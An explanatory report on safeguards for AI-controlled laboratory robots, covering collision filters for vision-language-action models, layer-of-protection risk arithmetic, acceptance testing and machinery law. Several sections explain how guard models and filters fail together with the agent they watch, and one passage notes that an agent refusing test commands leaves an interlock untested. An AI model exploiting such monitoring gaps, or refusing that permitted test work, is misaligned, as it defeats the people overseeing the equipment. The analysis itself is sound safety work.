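In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added such a filter, called AEGIS, to π0.5, a vision-language-action model for robot arms. A separate vision-language model first identifies the one object in the scene most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the picture, and depth cameras measure its position. Software then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the object and another around the gripper. The filter adjusts each command to keep the two ellipsoids apart, which takes about a third of a millisecond.

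Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 32 simulated scenes, each with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path, and ran each scene 50 times. The model could only move the gripper in straight lines in one version, but could also rotate the gripper in the other.

| Actions | Model | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Translation only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
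| Translation and rotation | π0.5 alone | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Translation and rotation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The filter improved both measures. Without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which could then block the object the arm was supposed to pick up. On the longest tasks, though, completion with rotation fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that are rare in its training data, and the model may behave erratically there. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real arm, where it avoided obstacles that the unfiltered model hit, but the paper gives no rates for those trials.

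The benchmark's scenes are designed to make collisions likely, so an ordinary bench would probably have fewer. With AEGIS, collisions still occurred in between a fifth and a third of runs. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) later reran AEGIS on the same benchmark with a different model to name the obstacles and found collisions in 30.75% of runs.

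### Moving hazards and ways round them

AEGIS measures the obstacle once, at the start of a run, and guards only the gripper. Agarwal's filter also guards the wrist and forearm, and tracks the hazard by following small patches of the camera image. The results below are averages over six conditions. The hazard moved in five of them and stood still in the other.

| System | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
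|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

These rates count any run in which the hazard shifted by more than a millimetre. If only direct contact with the robot counts, the rate is 53.9% for the unfiltered model and 13.2% with Agarwal's filter. But the hazards moved at 5 centimetres per second, and a person walks about 32 times faster.

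Agarwal also tested a small physical arm while someone carried a hazard across its path. With the filter, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs and completed its task in 11. Without the filter, it touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs and completed its task in 13. The filter probably does reduce contact, but with so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

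The closest safe command may also make no progress towards the target. If a bottle stands directly between the gripper and its target, the filter cancels the forward motion, the model commands it again, and the arm can stay in front of the bottle. The software in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) checks a few steps ahead along the model's planned path. If the path is blocked, it picks a route to the left or right and steers the arm towards it while still enforcing the barrier condition.

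This raised collision avoidance from 64.7% to 69.1% compared with their own run of AEGIS, and the share of tasks completed without a collision from 47.2% to 49.7%. Judging by the percentages, there were about 320 runs, so the second improvement amounts to eight runs and may be due to chance. Route guidance helped most when the arm had to pick up one object among others, where avoidance rose from 56% to 76%. Avoidance fell slightly in two of the four task groups. Finding a way round an obstacle is a planning problem, and a short detour solves only the easier cases.

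### How a proven filter still hits things

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the software has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. On a real bench, a filter needs correct perception, a correct model of how the robot moves, and a hazard that engineers can describe as a shape to avoid.

Ordinary perception errors can make a correctly working filter guard the wrong shape or the wrong object. To remove stray measurements, AEGIS discards the fifth of the points farthest from the object's centre. If those points belong to the handle of a jug, the ellipsoid may leave out the handle, and the filter will then keep the gripper away from only the rest of the jug. In 6 of the 624 runs in one of Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded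 a different object.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, but Agarwal's experiments suggest other causes too. When Agarwal gave the software the hazard's exact shape and position, collisions still occurred in 21.9% of runs with only the gripper guarded and in 14.4% with the wrist and forearm guarded too. The elbow and upper arm were unguarded in either case. The filter also only approximates how the arm's joints will carry out a command, and a few collisions may have happened when the arm knocked another object into the hazard.

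The motion model matters even for a perfectly placed ellipsoid. A robot that follows the barrier condition exactly has to brake at γ²h, where h is the margin. AEGIS uses γ = 10 per second. At a margin of 0.1 metres, this allows a speed of 1 metre per second but requires braking at 10 metres per second squared. The robot in the separation example brakes at less than a quarter of that rate and would overshoot. A lower γ makes the arm slow down earlier, so an installer should choose γ based on the robot's measured braking.

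An installer should also find out what the filter does when no command satisfies every condition. Agarwal's filter then sends the agent's original command, which removes the protection when the robot is most constrained. This would be unacceptable in a command gate. The filter should instead bring the arm to a stop in a way the installer has already tested.

Many hazards can't be defined as a shape for the robot to avoid. A filter can keep a gripper from hitting a bottle of acetone, but it can't detect the danger of putting the bottle on a heater. It also misses most other hazards that depend on context.

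The filter may also share the agent's errors if it gets some of its information from the agent, as it does in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They found that one small part of π0.5, an attention head, usually concentrates on the object the model is about to pick up. Their filter reads this signal at every step, treating that object as the target and every other object as an obstacle. Reading the signal takes less than a millisecond, and a separate tracker follows the objects as they move. With moving obstacles, collisions occurred in about 27% of runs, compared with 71% for a filter that located its obstacle only once.

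This works well when the agent is reaching for the right thing. If it mistakes a bottle of acid for water, its attention will probably be on the acid, and the filter will remove the acid from the list of obstacles. AEGIS uses a separate model to name obstacles, which helps, but two models looking at the same scene may both overlook a clear glass flask. Depth cameras often misread glass too. A laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive mat that detects people is less likely to make the same errors as the agent.

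Feng and colleagues propose judging a robot's controllability by both how often it satisfies its barrier conditions and how quickly its hardware interlocks respond. Dividing the work between computed filters and hardware interlocks seems sensible. A filter can protect glassware, prevent spills and keep an agent productive on a crowded bench. But even the best filters tested so far allow far too many collisions with people, and none of these research systems has a reliability rating. A technician who reaches into the arm's workspace should be able to rely on a rated protective stop, or on an arm too slow and weak to cause injury.

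## Estimating how much risk the combined safeguards remove

A laboratory robot may have a model that detects hazards, a gate that checks its commands and an enclosure with a rated protective stop. Each sometimes fails, and harm follows when all three fail at the same time. Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots use a method called layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often that will happen.

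### Multiplying through the layers

The analysis starts with how often a hazardous situation arises. It then multiplies by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the safeguard does not work on an occasion when it is needed:

accidents per year = hazardous situations per year × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The method became popular after a book on it appeared in 2001, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems. If a polymer reactor loses its cooling water, the pressure can burst a column and release flammable vapour. The plant had lost its cooling once in 15 years, so the team cautiously assumed 0.1 losses a year. They assigned a 0.1 chance of failing to each of four safeguards: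 the control loop that shuts off the steam, an operator who responds to an alarm, precautions against sparks, and rules that keep people out of the area. They assigned 0.01 to a relief valve. Multiplying these figures gives one accident in ten million years.

The reactor can also overheat because the control loop fails, which the team again estimated at 0.1 times a year. The loop can't protect the plant from its own failure, so the factor of 0.1 credited to it as a safeguard drops out of the calculation, and the estimated frequency is ten times higher. The same rule matters a great deal for an AI agent, which may both cause a hazardous situation and be expected to notice it.

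### What a safeguard may count for

British fuel depots adopted the method after an explosion at Buncefield in December 2005. A petrol tank there overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour ignited (Chambers and Pearson, *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, 2011). The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then published guidance on LOPA for such sites in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The table combines values from Frederickson's draft and from HSE's separate guidance on control systems with the bands that IEC 61508 sets for safety-rated functions.

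| Safeguard | Typical probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control loop | 0.1 |
| Operator who responds to an alarm | 0.1, or 0.01 with exceptional design and training |
| Trained person, no stress | 0.01 |
| Person under stress | 0.5 to 1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 |
| Safety-rated function, SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Safety-rated function, SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

By these figures, an emergency stop that a frightened technician has to reach in time deserves little or no credit.

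HSE counts a safeguard in the multiplication only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective safeguard detects the danger, determines what to do and does it in time, without help from another safeguard. A guard model that only sends a warning is therefore not a complete safeguard. An independent safeguard shares no sensor, valve or person with the other safeguards or with the cause of the danger. If a tank overflows because its gauge has stuck, an alarm that relies on the same gauge does not count as a safeguard. Engineers can keep checking the performance of an auditable safeguard. Frederickson's draft also requires each safeguard to cut the risk at least tenfold.

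A model's hazard awareness meets these conditions poorly. A model that avoids 80% of hazards cuts the risk only fivefold. HSE also counts the people who normally run a process as part of its ordinary control system, and an agent that takes over their job presumably belongs there too. Under the draft standard, an ordinary control system can be credited with a failure probability no lower than 0.1, so a model that avoided 99% of hazards in tests would still get credit for avoiding only 90%. If the agent created the danger by misreading a label, the strictest version of the method gives its awareness no credit.

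These rules are conservative by design. An installer can still estimate what awareness contributes, as long as they keep the estimate separate from any formal claim.

### Twenty hazardous situations a year

The following figures are invented for illustration. An agent meets 20 hazardous situations a year, and each one that no safeguard stops causes a harmful event, such as a fire, a spill or a collision. The model detects the hazard and avoids harm in 80% of the situations. An interlock covers 90% of the situations and fails in 1% of those it covers.

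- With awareness alone, the model misses 20 × 0.2 = 4 situations a year.
- With the interlock alone, 2 situations a year fall outside its coverage. It also fails in 1% of the other 18, which adds 0.18, for a total of 2.18.
- With both, the model misses a fifth of those 2.18, which leaves 0.436 harmful events a year, or about one every 2.3 years.

Of the 0.436, 0.4 come from situations that the interlock was never designed to stop. Its actual failures contribute only 0.036.

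In symbols, let N be the number of situations, a the share that awareness avoids, c the interlock's coverage and q its probability of failure on demand:

harmful events per year = N × (1 − a) × (1 − c(1 − q))

The interlock alone removes more risk than awareness alone when c(1 − q) is greater than a, which requires coverage above 0.8 / 0.99, or about 81%. Below that, a model that misses one hazard in five protects better than a device that fails one time in a hundred. The ranking of engineering controls above administrative ones therefore holds only when the device covers most of the danger. The sharps container in the injury studies covered too little of it to meet that condition.

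The next table keeps the interlock's failure rate at 1% and varies the other two figures. The entries are harmful events a year.

| Interlock coverage | No awareness | 50% awareness | 80% awareness | 95% awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interlock | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 10.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

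A laboratory with an excellent model and no interlock has about as many events a year (1) as one with a mediocre model and a good interlock (1.1). But the first laboratory depends on the model's judgement for every hazard, including the lethal ones, while the second depends on it mainly for the tenth of situations that the interlock doesn't cover.

HSE uses a probability of failure on demand for safeguards that act no more than about once a year. For safeguards that act more often, it uses a failure rate per hour, as with the protective stops in the previous section. With 18 covered situations a year, someone would soon notice a welded relay, so a real interlock would need a failure rate per hour. The 1% here is better read as the share of occasions on which the interlock misses a danger it should catch.

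### Coverage against reliability

With both safeguards in place, the installer might improve any of the three figures:

| Improvement | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.436 |
| Interlock fails in 0.1% of covered situations instead of 1% | 0.404 |
| Interlock covers 95% of situations instead of 90% | 0.238 |
| Model avoids 90% of situations instead of 80% | 0.218 |

Extending the interlock to half of the situations it leaves out reduces harm by 45%, while making it ten times more reliable reduces harm by only 7%. Buyers can easily overlook the importance of coverage because it depends on what happens in the laboratory, whereas a manufacturer can print a reliability rating on the box.

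A formal LOPA handles coverage by analysing each kind of situation separately. The interlock counts as a layer that reduces the risk a hundredfold when a hand enters the robot's enclosure, but it doesn't count as a layer when acetone is on the heater. Separate estimates are more informative than one average, but they work only if the list of situations is complete. HSE reports that a review of earlier LOPA studies found incomplete lists of the events that could start an accident. A missing event adds nothing to the calculated risk, so an incomplete analysis makes the system look safer than a thorough one would.

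The number of situations also needs to be measured against exposure, such as hours of work or tool calls. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a count of failures is not a rate unless someone also records the exposure. For example, an agent with three near misses in 500 commands has 100 times the near-miss rate of an agent with three in 50,000.

### Safeguards that fail together

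The figure of 0.436 assumes that the model avoids hazards outside the interlock's coverage as reliably as it avoids the rest. It may well be worse at them. An installer leaves out hazards that are unusual or hard to specify, and these may also be hard for a model to recognise. Suppose the model still avoids 80% of all situations, but only half of those the interlock doesn't cover. It then misses 1 of those 2 situations a year, and the total more than doubles, to 1.03. Testing the model and the interlock separately on the full range of situations would give the same scores as before.

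A shared sensor causes a more direct kind of common-cause failure. Suppose the interlock unlocks the heater only after reading the vial's label through the agent's camera. A smear on the lens could then mislead both the agent and the interlock. If that happened in 5% of the covered situations, it would cause 0.9 harmful events a year by itself. With the 0.4 from uncovered situations, the total would be about 1.3, or three times the original estimate. A separate barcode reader for the interlock would remove this shared fault, though the camera and the reader would both still misidentify a mislabeled vial.

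The next case replaces the interlock with a guard model that also misses 20% of hazards. If the two models' errors were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of situations, or 0.8 a year. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together, the chance that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each model's chance of missing a hazard. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.68, the agent and the guard would both miss the hazard in 14.9% of the situations, or 3.0 a year. The guard would prevent only one of the agent's four misses a year, although it catches 80% of hazards when tested alone.

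Forecasting is only a rough proxy for noticing hazards, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong at once, however independently they think. A guard also has different instructions from the agent and no task to finish, so some of its errors should differ from the agent's. The true correlation between their errors at a laboratory bench could be well below 0.68, but assuming it is zero would be unsafe.

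A guard from another developer may help less than expected, because it can make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These figures don't measure how often both models were wrong, so they can't replace ρ in the formula, but they do show how a guard can approve an agent's mistake. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

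*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But each error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, so surprising events account for part of the correlation.

When safeguards share parts or errors, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends replacing LOPA with fault tree analysis. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A dirty lens would appear once in the tree, with branches to both the agent and the interlock, so the calculation would not count it as two separate failures. The analyst still has to estimate the probability of a dirty lens, and the tree includes only the shared causes the analyst has identified.

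### Why a benchmark score is not a failure probability

A model's failure rate on a hazard benchmark can be a poor estimate of its probability of failure in a laboratory, first because the mix of cases may differ. Suppose a model avoids 95% of hazards that involve visible objects and 50% of those that involve clear liquids. On a benchmark where two-thirds of the cases involve visible objects, it avoids 80% of hazards. In a laboratory where two-thirds involve clear liquids, the same model avoids 65%, and the estimate rises from 4 harmful events a year to 7.

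Repeated errors are the other problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random. They therefore run each task several times and calculate consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. For two models with an accuracy of 80%, consistency is 0.36 if the model succeeds in 80% of runs on each task, and 1 if it always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

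The difference matters if the laboratory's 20 situations are all the same, such as a weekly delivery of one unusual solvent. The random model will miss about 4 of them. The consistent model has an 80% chance of missing none and a 20% chance of missing all 20. Both average 4 misses, but the consistent model is easier to manage because one test with that solvent shows whether it misses them, and if it does, the installer can write a limit for that solvent. If the random model passes the same test, it could still miss later deliveries.

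Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. The tasks were done in software, without physical equipment, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a higher average score will cause fewer repeated accidents.

For the combined calculation, the installer needs to know how often the model avoids the hazards that the interlock lets through, which is a more specific figure than a benchmark provides. Tests at the laboratory should therefore concentrate on those hazards, with many runs of each and small changes in wording, lighting and position.

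### A Bayesian formula for automation risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula with a similar structure for AI systems in any field:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the AI system makes an error. P(H | F, A) is the chance that an error leads to harm at a given level of automation, A, and E[S | H] is the average cost of that harm. In the main numerical example, a lender's AI handles 1,000 applications a month and gets 3% of them wrong, and each error that leads to harm costs $50,000 on average. If 85% of the errors lead to harm, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, the expected loss falls to $225,000, although the model is no more accurate.

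The laboratory example fits the formula. For each hazardous situation, P(F) is the model's miss rate of 0.2, and P(H | F, A) is 0.109, the share that the interlock lets through. At an assumed $10,000 per harmful event, 20 situations a year would cost about $4,360. The formula makes the cost of harm explicit, which a count of events does not. It also separates the developer's contribution from the installer's. But 0.109 combines the interlock's gaps with its failures, so the formula no longer shows the distinction that mattered most in the calculation.

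Srivastava and Sah argue that when most errors lead to harm, spending should shift from the model to the controls around it, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The formula multiplies the two factors, so the benefit of reducing one by a fixed amount depends on the size of the other. In the laboratory, cutting the model's miss rate by one percentage point prevents 0.022 harmful events a year, while cutting the 10.9% that the interlock lets through by one point prevents 0.04. If the interlock let more through, improving the model would prevent more harm. Their advice can still be right where weak controls are cheap to improve, as they often are. Halving either factor halves the loss, so an installer should start with whichever costs less to halve.

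The formula also assumes that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the AI system makes errors. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may be false, for example if people test a highly automated system more carefully. They leave tests of the framework against real incidents to future work. The expected loss it calculates can also mislead, since it might be the same for a hundred broken flasks and one serious burn. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

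### Deciding with uncertain numbers

A fair objection is that this arithmetic makes guesses look more precise than they are. In Frederickson's example, the team added an automatic steam cut-off and estimated one accident in a billion years. No plant can test that figure, and if an unlisted cause led to an accident once in 10,000 years, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

Experience with real studies supports the objection. Chambers and Pearson discuss the analyses that fuel companies submitted after Buncefield. Some companies claimed that an operator would err only once in 1,000 times, a rate that specialists considered very low unless strong evidence supported it. One engineer didn't know where the company's error rates came from, only that it had always used them. Some companies used data on blowouts at offshore platforms to estimate the chance that petrol vapour would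 ignite. Some treated safeguards as independent even though those safeguards relied on the same operator or valve. HSL (2016), the regulator's laboratory, warns that the method is not well suited to complex systems, because their safeguards often depend on each other.

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) applies LOPA to a plant run by people and AI together and estimates an accident probability of one in ten million. This estimate assumes that the ordinary control system has a failure probability of 0.01. With 0.1, the lowest failure probability the draft standard allows, the result would be ten times higher.

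Some accidents are also larger than anyone planned for. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. According to Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, the flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. Estimating the probability of the expected leak more precisely would not have helped.

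Waiting for accidents is a slow way to check an estimate. A laboratory that averages 0.436 harmful events a year has a 65% chance of having none in a given year (e^−0.436). Even if the model's awareness prevented no harmful events and the true rate were 2.18, about one year in nine would pass without one.

An installer can respond by using ranges. Suppose awareness could be anywhere from 60% to 90% and coverage from 80% to 95%, while the interlock still fails in 1% of covered situations. The result then ranges from 0.12 to 1.7 harmful events a year. That fourteenfold spread is too wide to justify quoting 0.436 to three digits. But uncovered situations cause 84% of the harm at the low end and 96% at the high end, so a more reliable interlock would prevent few accidents anywhere in the range.

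The calculation therefore supports working on coverage first, and deciding by severity which hazards may stay uncovered. HSE's guidance treats a scenario that could kill one person as broadly acceptable if it happens less than once in 100,000 years. If roughly one in 1,000 of the laboratory's harmful events would kill someone, the uncovered situations alone would cause a death about every 2,500 years, which is 40 times the threshold rate. To reach the threshold through the model's awareness alone, the model would have to miss fewer than 0.5% of these situations. Showing that would take about 600 tests without a miss, on hazards that resemble the laboratory's own.

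If a hazard that no engineering control covers could kill someone, the installer should remove it or extend a control to it, even if the model has handled it correctly in every test. If the worst outcome is a cracked flask or a spoiled sample, a model that notices four in five such hazards is a useful safeguard, and often the only practical one.

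## Approving an installation and keeping its safeguards working

The calculations in the previous section cover only random part failures, but an interlock can also fail because someone wired it wrongly during installation or later taped its switch down. A named person should therefore check the safeguards on the equipment itself before the agent runs, and someone has to keep checking them for as long as it runs.

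### What the approver needs to see

For each hazard on the list, the approver should see which control the installer chose, which tier it belongs to, why the installer rejected the higher tiers, and how the control performed when tested on the assumption that the model was wrong. The reasons for rejecting higher tiers are easy to leave out, but writing them down forces the installer to consider whether the hazard could be eliminated and lets the approver dispute them. The approver should accept "too expensive" as a reason only if the installer states the price.

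For the chemistry bench, part of the list might look like this:

| Hazard | Control and tier | Why nothing higher | Test with the model assumed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gas | No gas line to the bench (elimination) | Already the highest tier | Trace every pipe |
| Heater boils a flammable solvent | Barcode look-up and a limit for each vial in the heater's driver (engineering) | The experiments need both heat and solvents | Request 80 °C for a vial of water with an acetone barcode |
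| Heater runs on after its probe slips out | Thermal fuse (engineering) | A heater too weak to overheat would be too slow | Leave the probe in air until the fuse cuts the power, then fit a new fuse |
| Arm hits someone | Enclosure with a rated protective stop (engineering) | A harmless arm couldn't lift the racks | Command full speed, then open the door |
| Wrong barcode on a vial | A second person checks new labels (administrative) | No sensor on the bench can identify the liquid | Plant mislabelled vials of water and count how many the checker finds |

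The tester should send the dangerous commands from a short script that uses the agent's account and network connection. Asking the agent to send them is a poor substitute, because if the agent refuses, the commands never reach the interlock and it goes untested.

The last row has no engineering control, so its test measures how often a person notices a mislabeled vial. If the checker finds six of ten planted vials, the approver knows roughly how much protection the check gives and can decide whether the bench should handle anything that would be dangerous if mislabeled.

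### An acceptance procedure for the bench

1. Record the model version, its instructions and tools, the driver versions, every limit in the command gate and the position of each device. The approval covers only this configuration.
2. Log in with the agent's account and try to reach each device by every route, including routes around the gate. Close any that work.
3. Send each forbidden command in a simulator, then on the real bench with plastic vials of water. Test just below and just above each limit, for instance at 79 °C and 81 °C.
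4. With nobody in reach, run the arm at full speed with its heaviest load, open the door and measure how far the arm travels. Shut the door and confirm that the arm stays still until someone presses the reset button, even if commands are waiting.
5. Disconnect the network, the camera, the gate and the mains power, one at a time. The bench should reach a safe state each time, and nothing should move when the connection returns.
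6. Run the agent on the hazards that no engineering control covers, many times each, with changes in wording and lighting.
7. With the hardware disconnected, slip some dangerous requests into the approval queue and record how many the chemist refuses.
8. Have the staff run the bench for an hour without the agent.

A single pass in steps 3 to 5 shows that the installer connected and set the safeguard correctly. It gives almost no information about how often the safeguard will fail, so the approver has to rely on the ratings of its parts for that. In steps 6 and 7, a model or a person can pass once and fail the next time, so the approver needs a count of successes and failures. Someone other than the person who built the bench should sign the approval.

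### Official advice on AI in industrial plant

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, as in a waterworks or a power station. The agencies wrote this voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure, but most of it suits a laboratory too.

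It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods. This still allows an agent to choose a temperature, provided that something else decides which temperatures are safe. At a bench without a limit for each vial, the agent makes a safety decision every time it chooses a temperature.

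The advice on data flows is harder to apply to an embodied agent. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the system has no standing connection back into the plant. This works for software that predicts when a pump will wear out, but an agent that runs the pump has to send commands in, so its installer can't follow the advice fully. The closest equivalent is a gate that accepts individual commands through one monitored route and gives the agent no general access to the network behind it. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can grow before operators notice it.

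The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, at thresholds that operators set in advance. They also warn that people who rely on AI lose the skills to run the plant by hand. A manual fallback is of little use if nobody has practised it, which is the reason for the eighth step above.

Their order of testing is the usual one for industrial software: first on dedicated test systems, then with real hardware that isn't in production, and only then in the plant. They add that operators should know how false alarms compare with real ones, and should log the agent's actions under a separate identity. Without one, an investigator could not tell whether the agent or a chemist had set the heater to 120 °C.

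### The European machinery law and its 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It makes the three-step order of ISO 12100 a legal duty for manufacturers. Several of its other requirements bear directly on agents:

- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
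- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning.
- A failure of the power supply or the communication network must not create a hazardous situation.
- Users must be able to test the safety functions, where applicable.
- Emergency stops must back up other safeguards and can't replace them.
- The machine must record changes to its software and be able to show which safety software it is running.

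The Regulation's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds machinery and puts it into service for their own use, and "machinery" includes several machines that work together as a whole. A laboratory that joins an arm, a conveyor and a heater into one automated cell may therefore have a manufacturer's duties. The Regulation exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories", but a standard industrial arm on a permanent bench would probably not qualify.

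The law also makes it harder to rely on a model for protection. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess six categories of product, including safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A vision model that stops the arm when it sees a person could fall into this category, but a light curtain that does the same job does not. The definitions don't explain "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the category covers a model that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it. An installer can avoid the question by using the light curtain for the safety function.

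In July 2026 the European Union changed how the Machinery Regulation fits with its AI Act. It moved machinery to a different part of the Act's list of regulated products, and the Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, in rules that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws. The Machinery Regulation still applies from January 2027. Until the new rules arrive, manufacturers can use technical standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

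The amendment partly answers an earlier criticism by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), who complained in *Embodied AI* that the two laws overlapped confusingly, with one requiring manufacturers to keep records of safety decisions for a year and the other for at least six months. Keeping the records for a year would have met both requirements. Their other objections still stand. They doubt that laboratories that normally test materials and locks can evaluate a robot that moves freely through homes and shops, and they ask what the duty to make a machine correctable "at all times" means when the machine acts by itself.

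### What US workplace rules ask for

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its older rules on guarding and maintenance apply to them. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury.

The lockout rule matters most here. Before servicing a machine that could start unexpectedly, workers must cut its energy at a physical device, such as a disconnect switch, and lock that device off. Push buttons and other control circuits don't count, so telling the agent to pause or revoking its access in the gate is no substitute for locking off the arm's power. The rule exempts minor, routine adjustments during production, but only if something else protects the worker effectively. Employers must also inspect their lockout procedures at least once a year.

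Laboratories that use hazardous chemicals also need a written plan. It must list the operations that require the employer's advance approval and describe how the laboratory makes sure that fume hoods and other protective equipment work. The laboratory must review the plan every year. An agent's approval record would fit well in this plan.

### Injuries from AI-controlled machines

There is little evidence on how often AI-controlled machines injure workers. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature from 2010 to 2025 on AI and workers' health. Of the 216 sources included, 27 dealt with physical trauma, and only 11 of those were primary research. By comparison, 120 dealt with job losses and disruption of the labour market.

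The review cites a strong correlation (0.717) between how widely businesses in each EU country had adopted AI and the country's rate of workplace accidents in 2021. This is weak evidence about robots because AI adoption includes office software, and countries differ in their industries and in how fully employers report accidents. Another study in the review linked AI-based supervision to higher odds of injury, but software that manages workers can cause injuries by rushing them, even if it controls no equipment.

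For physical trauma, the proposed controls include design that considers workers from the start, safety training, independent audits, systems that operators can understand, and reliable ways to shut a system down. Design and shutdown can be engineering controls, while training and audits are administrative. Fewer than half of the review's sources proposed any control for any hazard, and researchers had tested almost none of the proposed controls. An approver can use the review as a list of ideas but not to choose between them, and the injury studies of ordinary machinery remain a better guide.

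Incident databases don't fill the gap. Schulte and colleagues found that the main collections of AI incidents lack a common format and make it hard to find cases that involve workers. Public disputes can be more visible than confirmed accidents. In November 2025, for example, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. The company denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance. A complaint gives only one side's account, but a buyer of any humanoid can have someone measure the force of its blows without waiting for a court to rule.

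### How often people bypass guards

Conventional robots have a longer record of accidents. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. In the United States, the NIOSH researcher Larry Layne identified 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017. Most of the victims were struck by a stationary robot operating under its own power, and many of these accidents happened during maintenance. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* notes that accidents with stationary robots commonly cause severe finger injuries, including amputations, often by pinching.

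Experience and training don't reliably prevent such accidents. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes the death in 1984 of a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience, who was trapped between the back of a robot and a steel safety bar three weeks after finishing a week of robotics training.

Maintenance is dangerous partly because it brings people inside the guards, and they often disable the guards to get the work done. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that the German accident insurers' research institute ran between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated on average that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines (17.2% temporarily, for a particular task, and 10% permanently). A permanent bypass is worse because it also endangers people who don't know about it.

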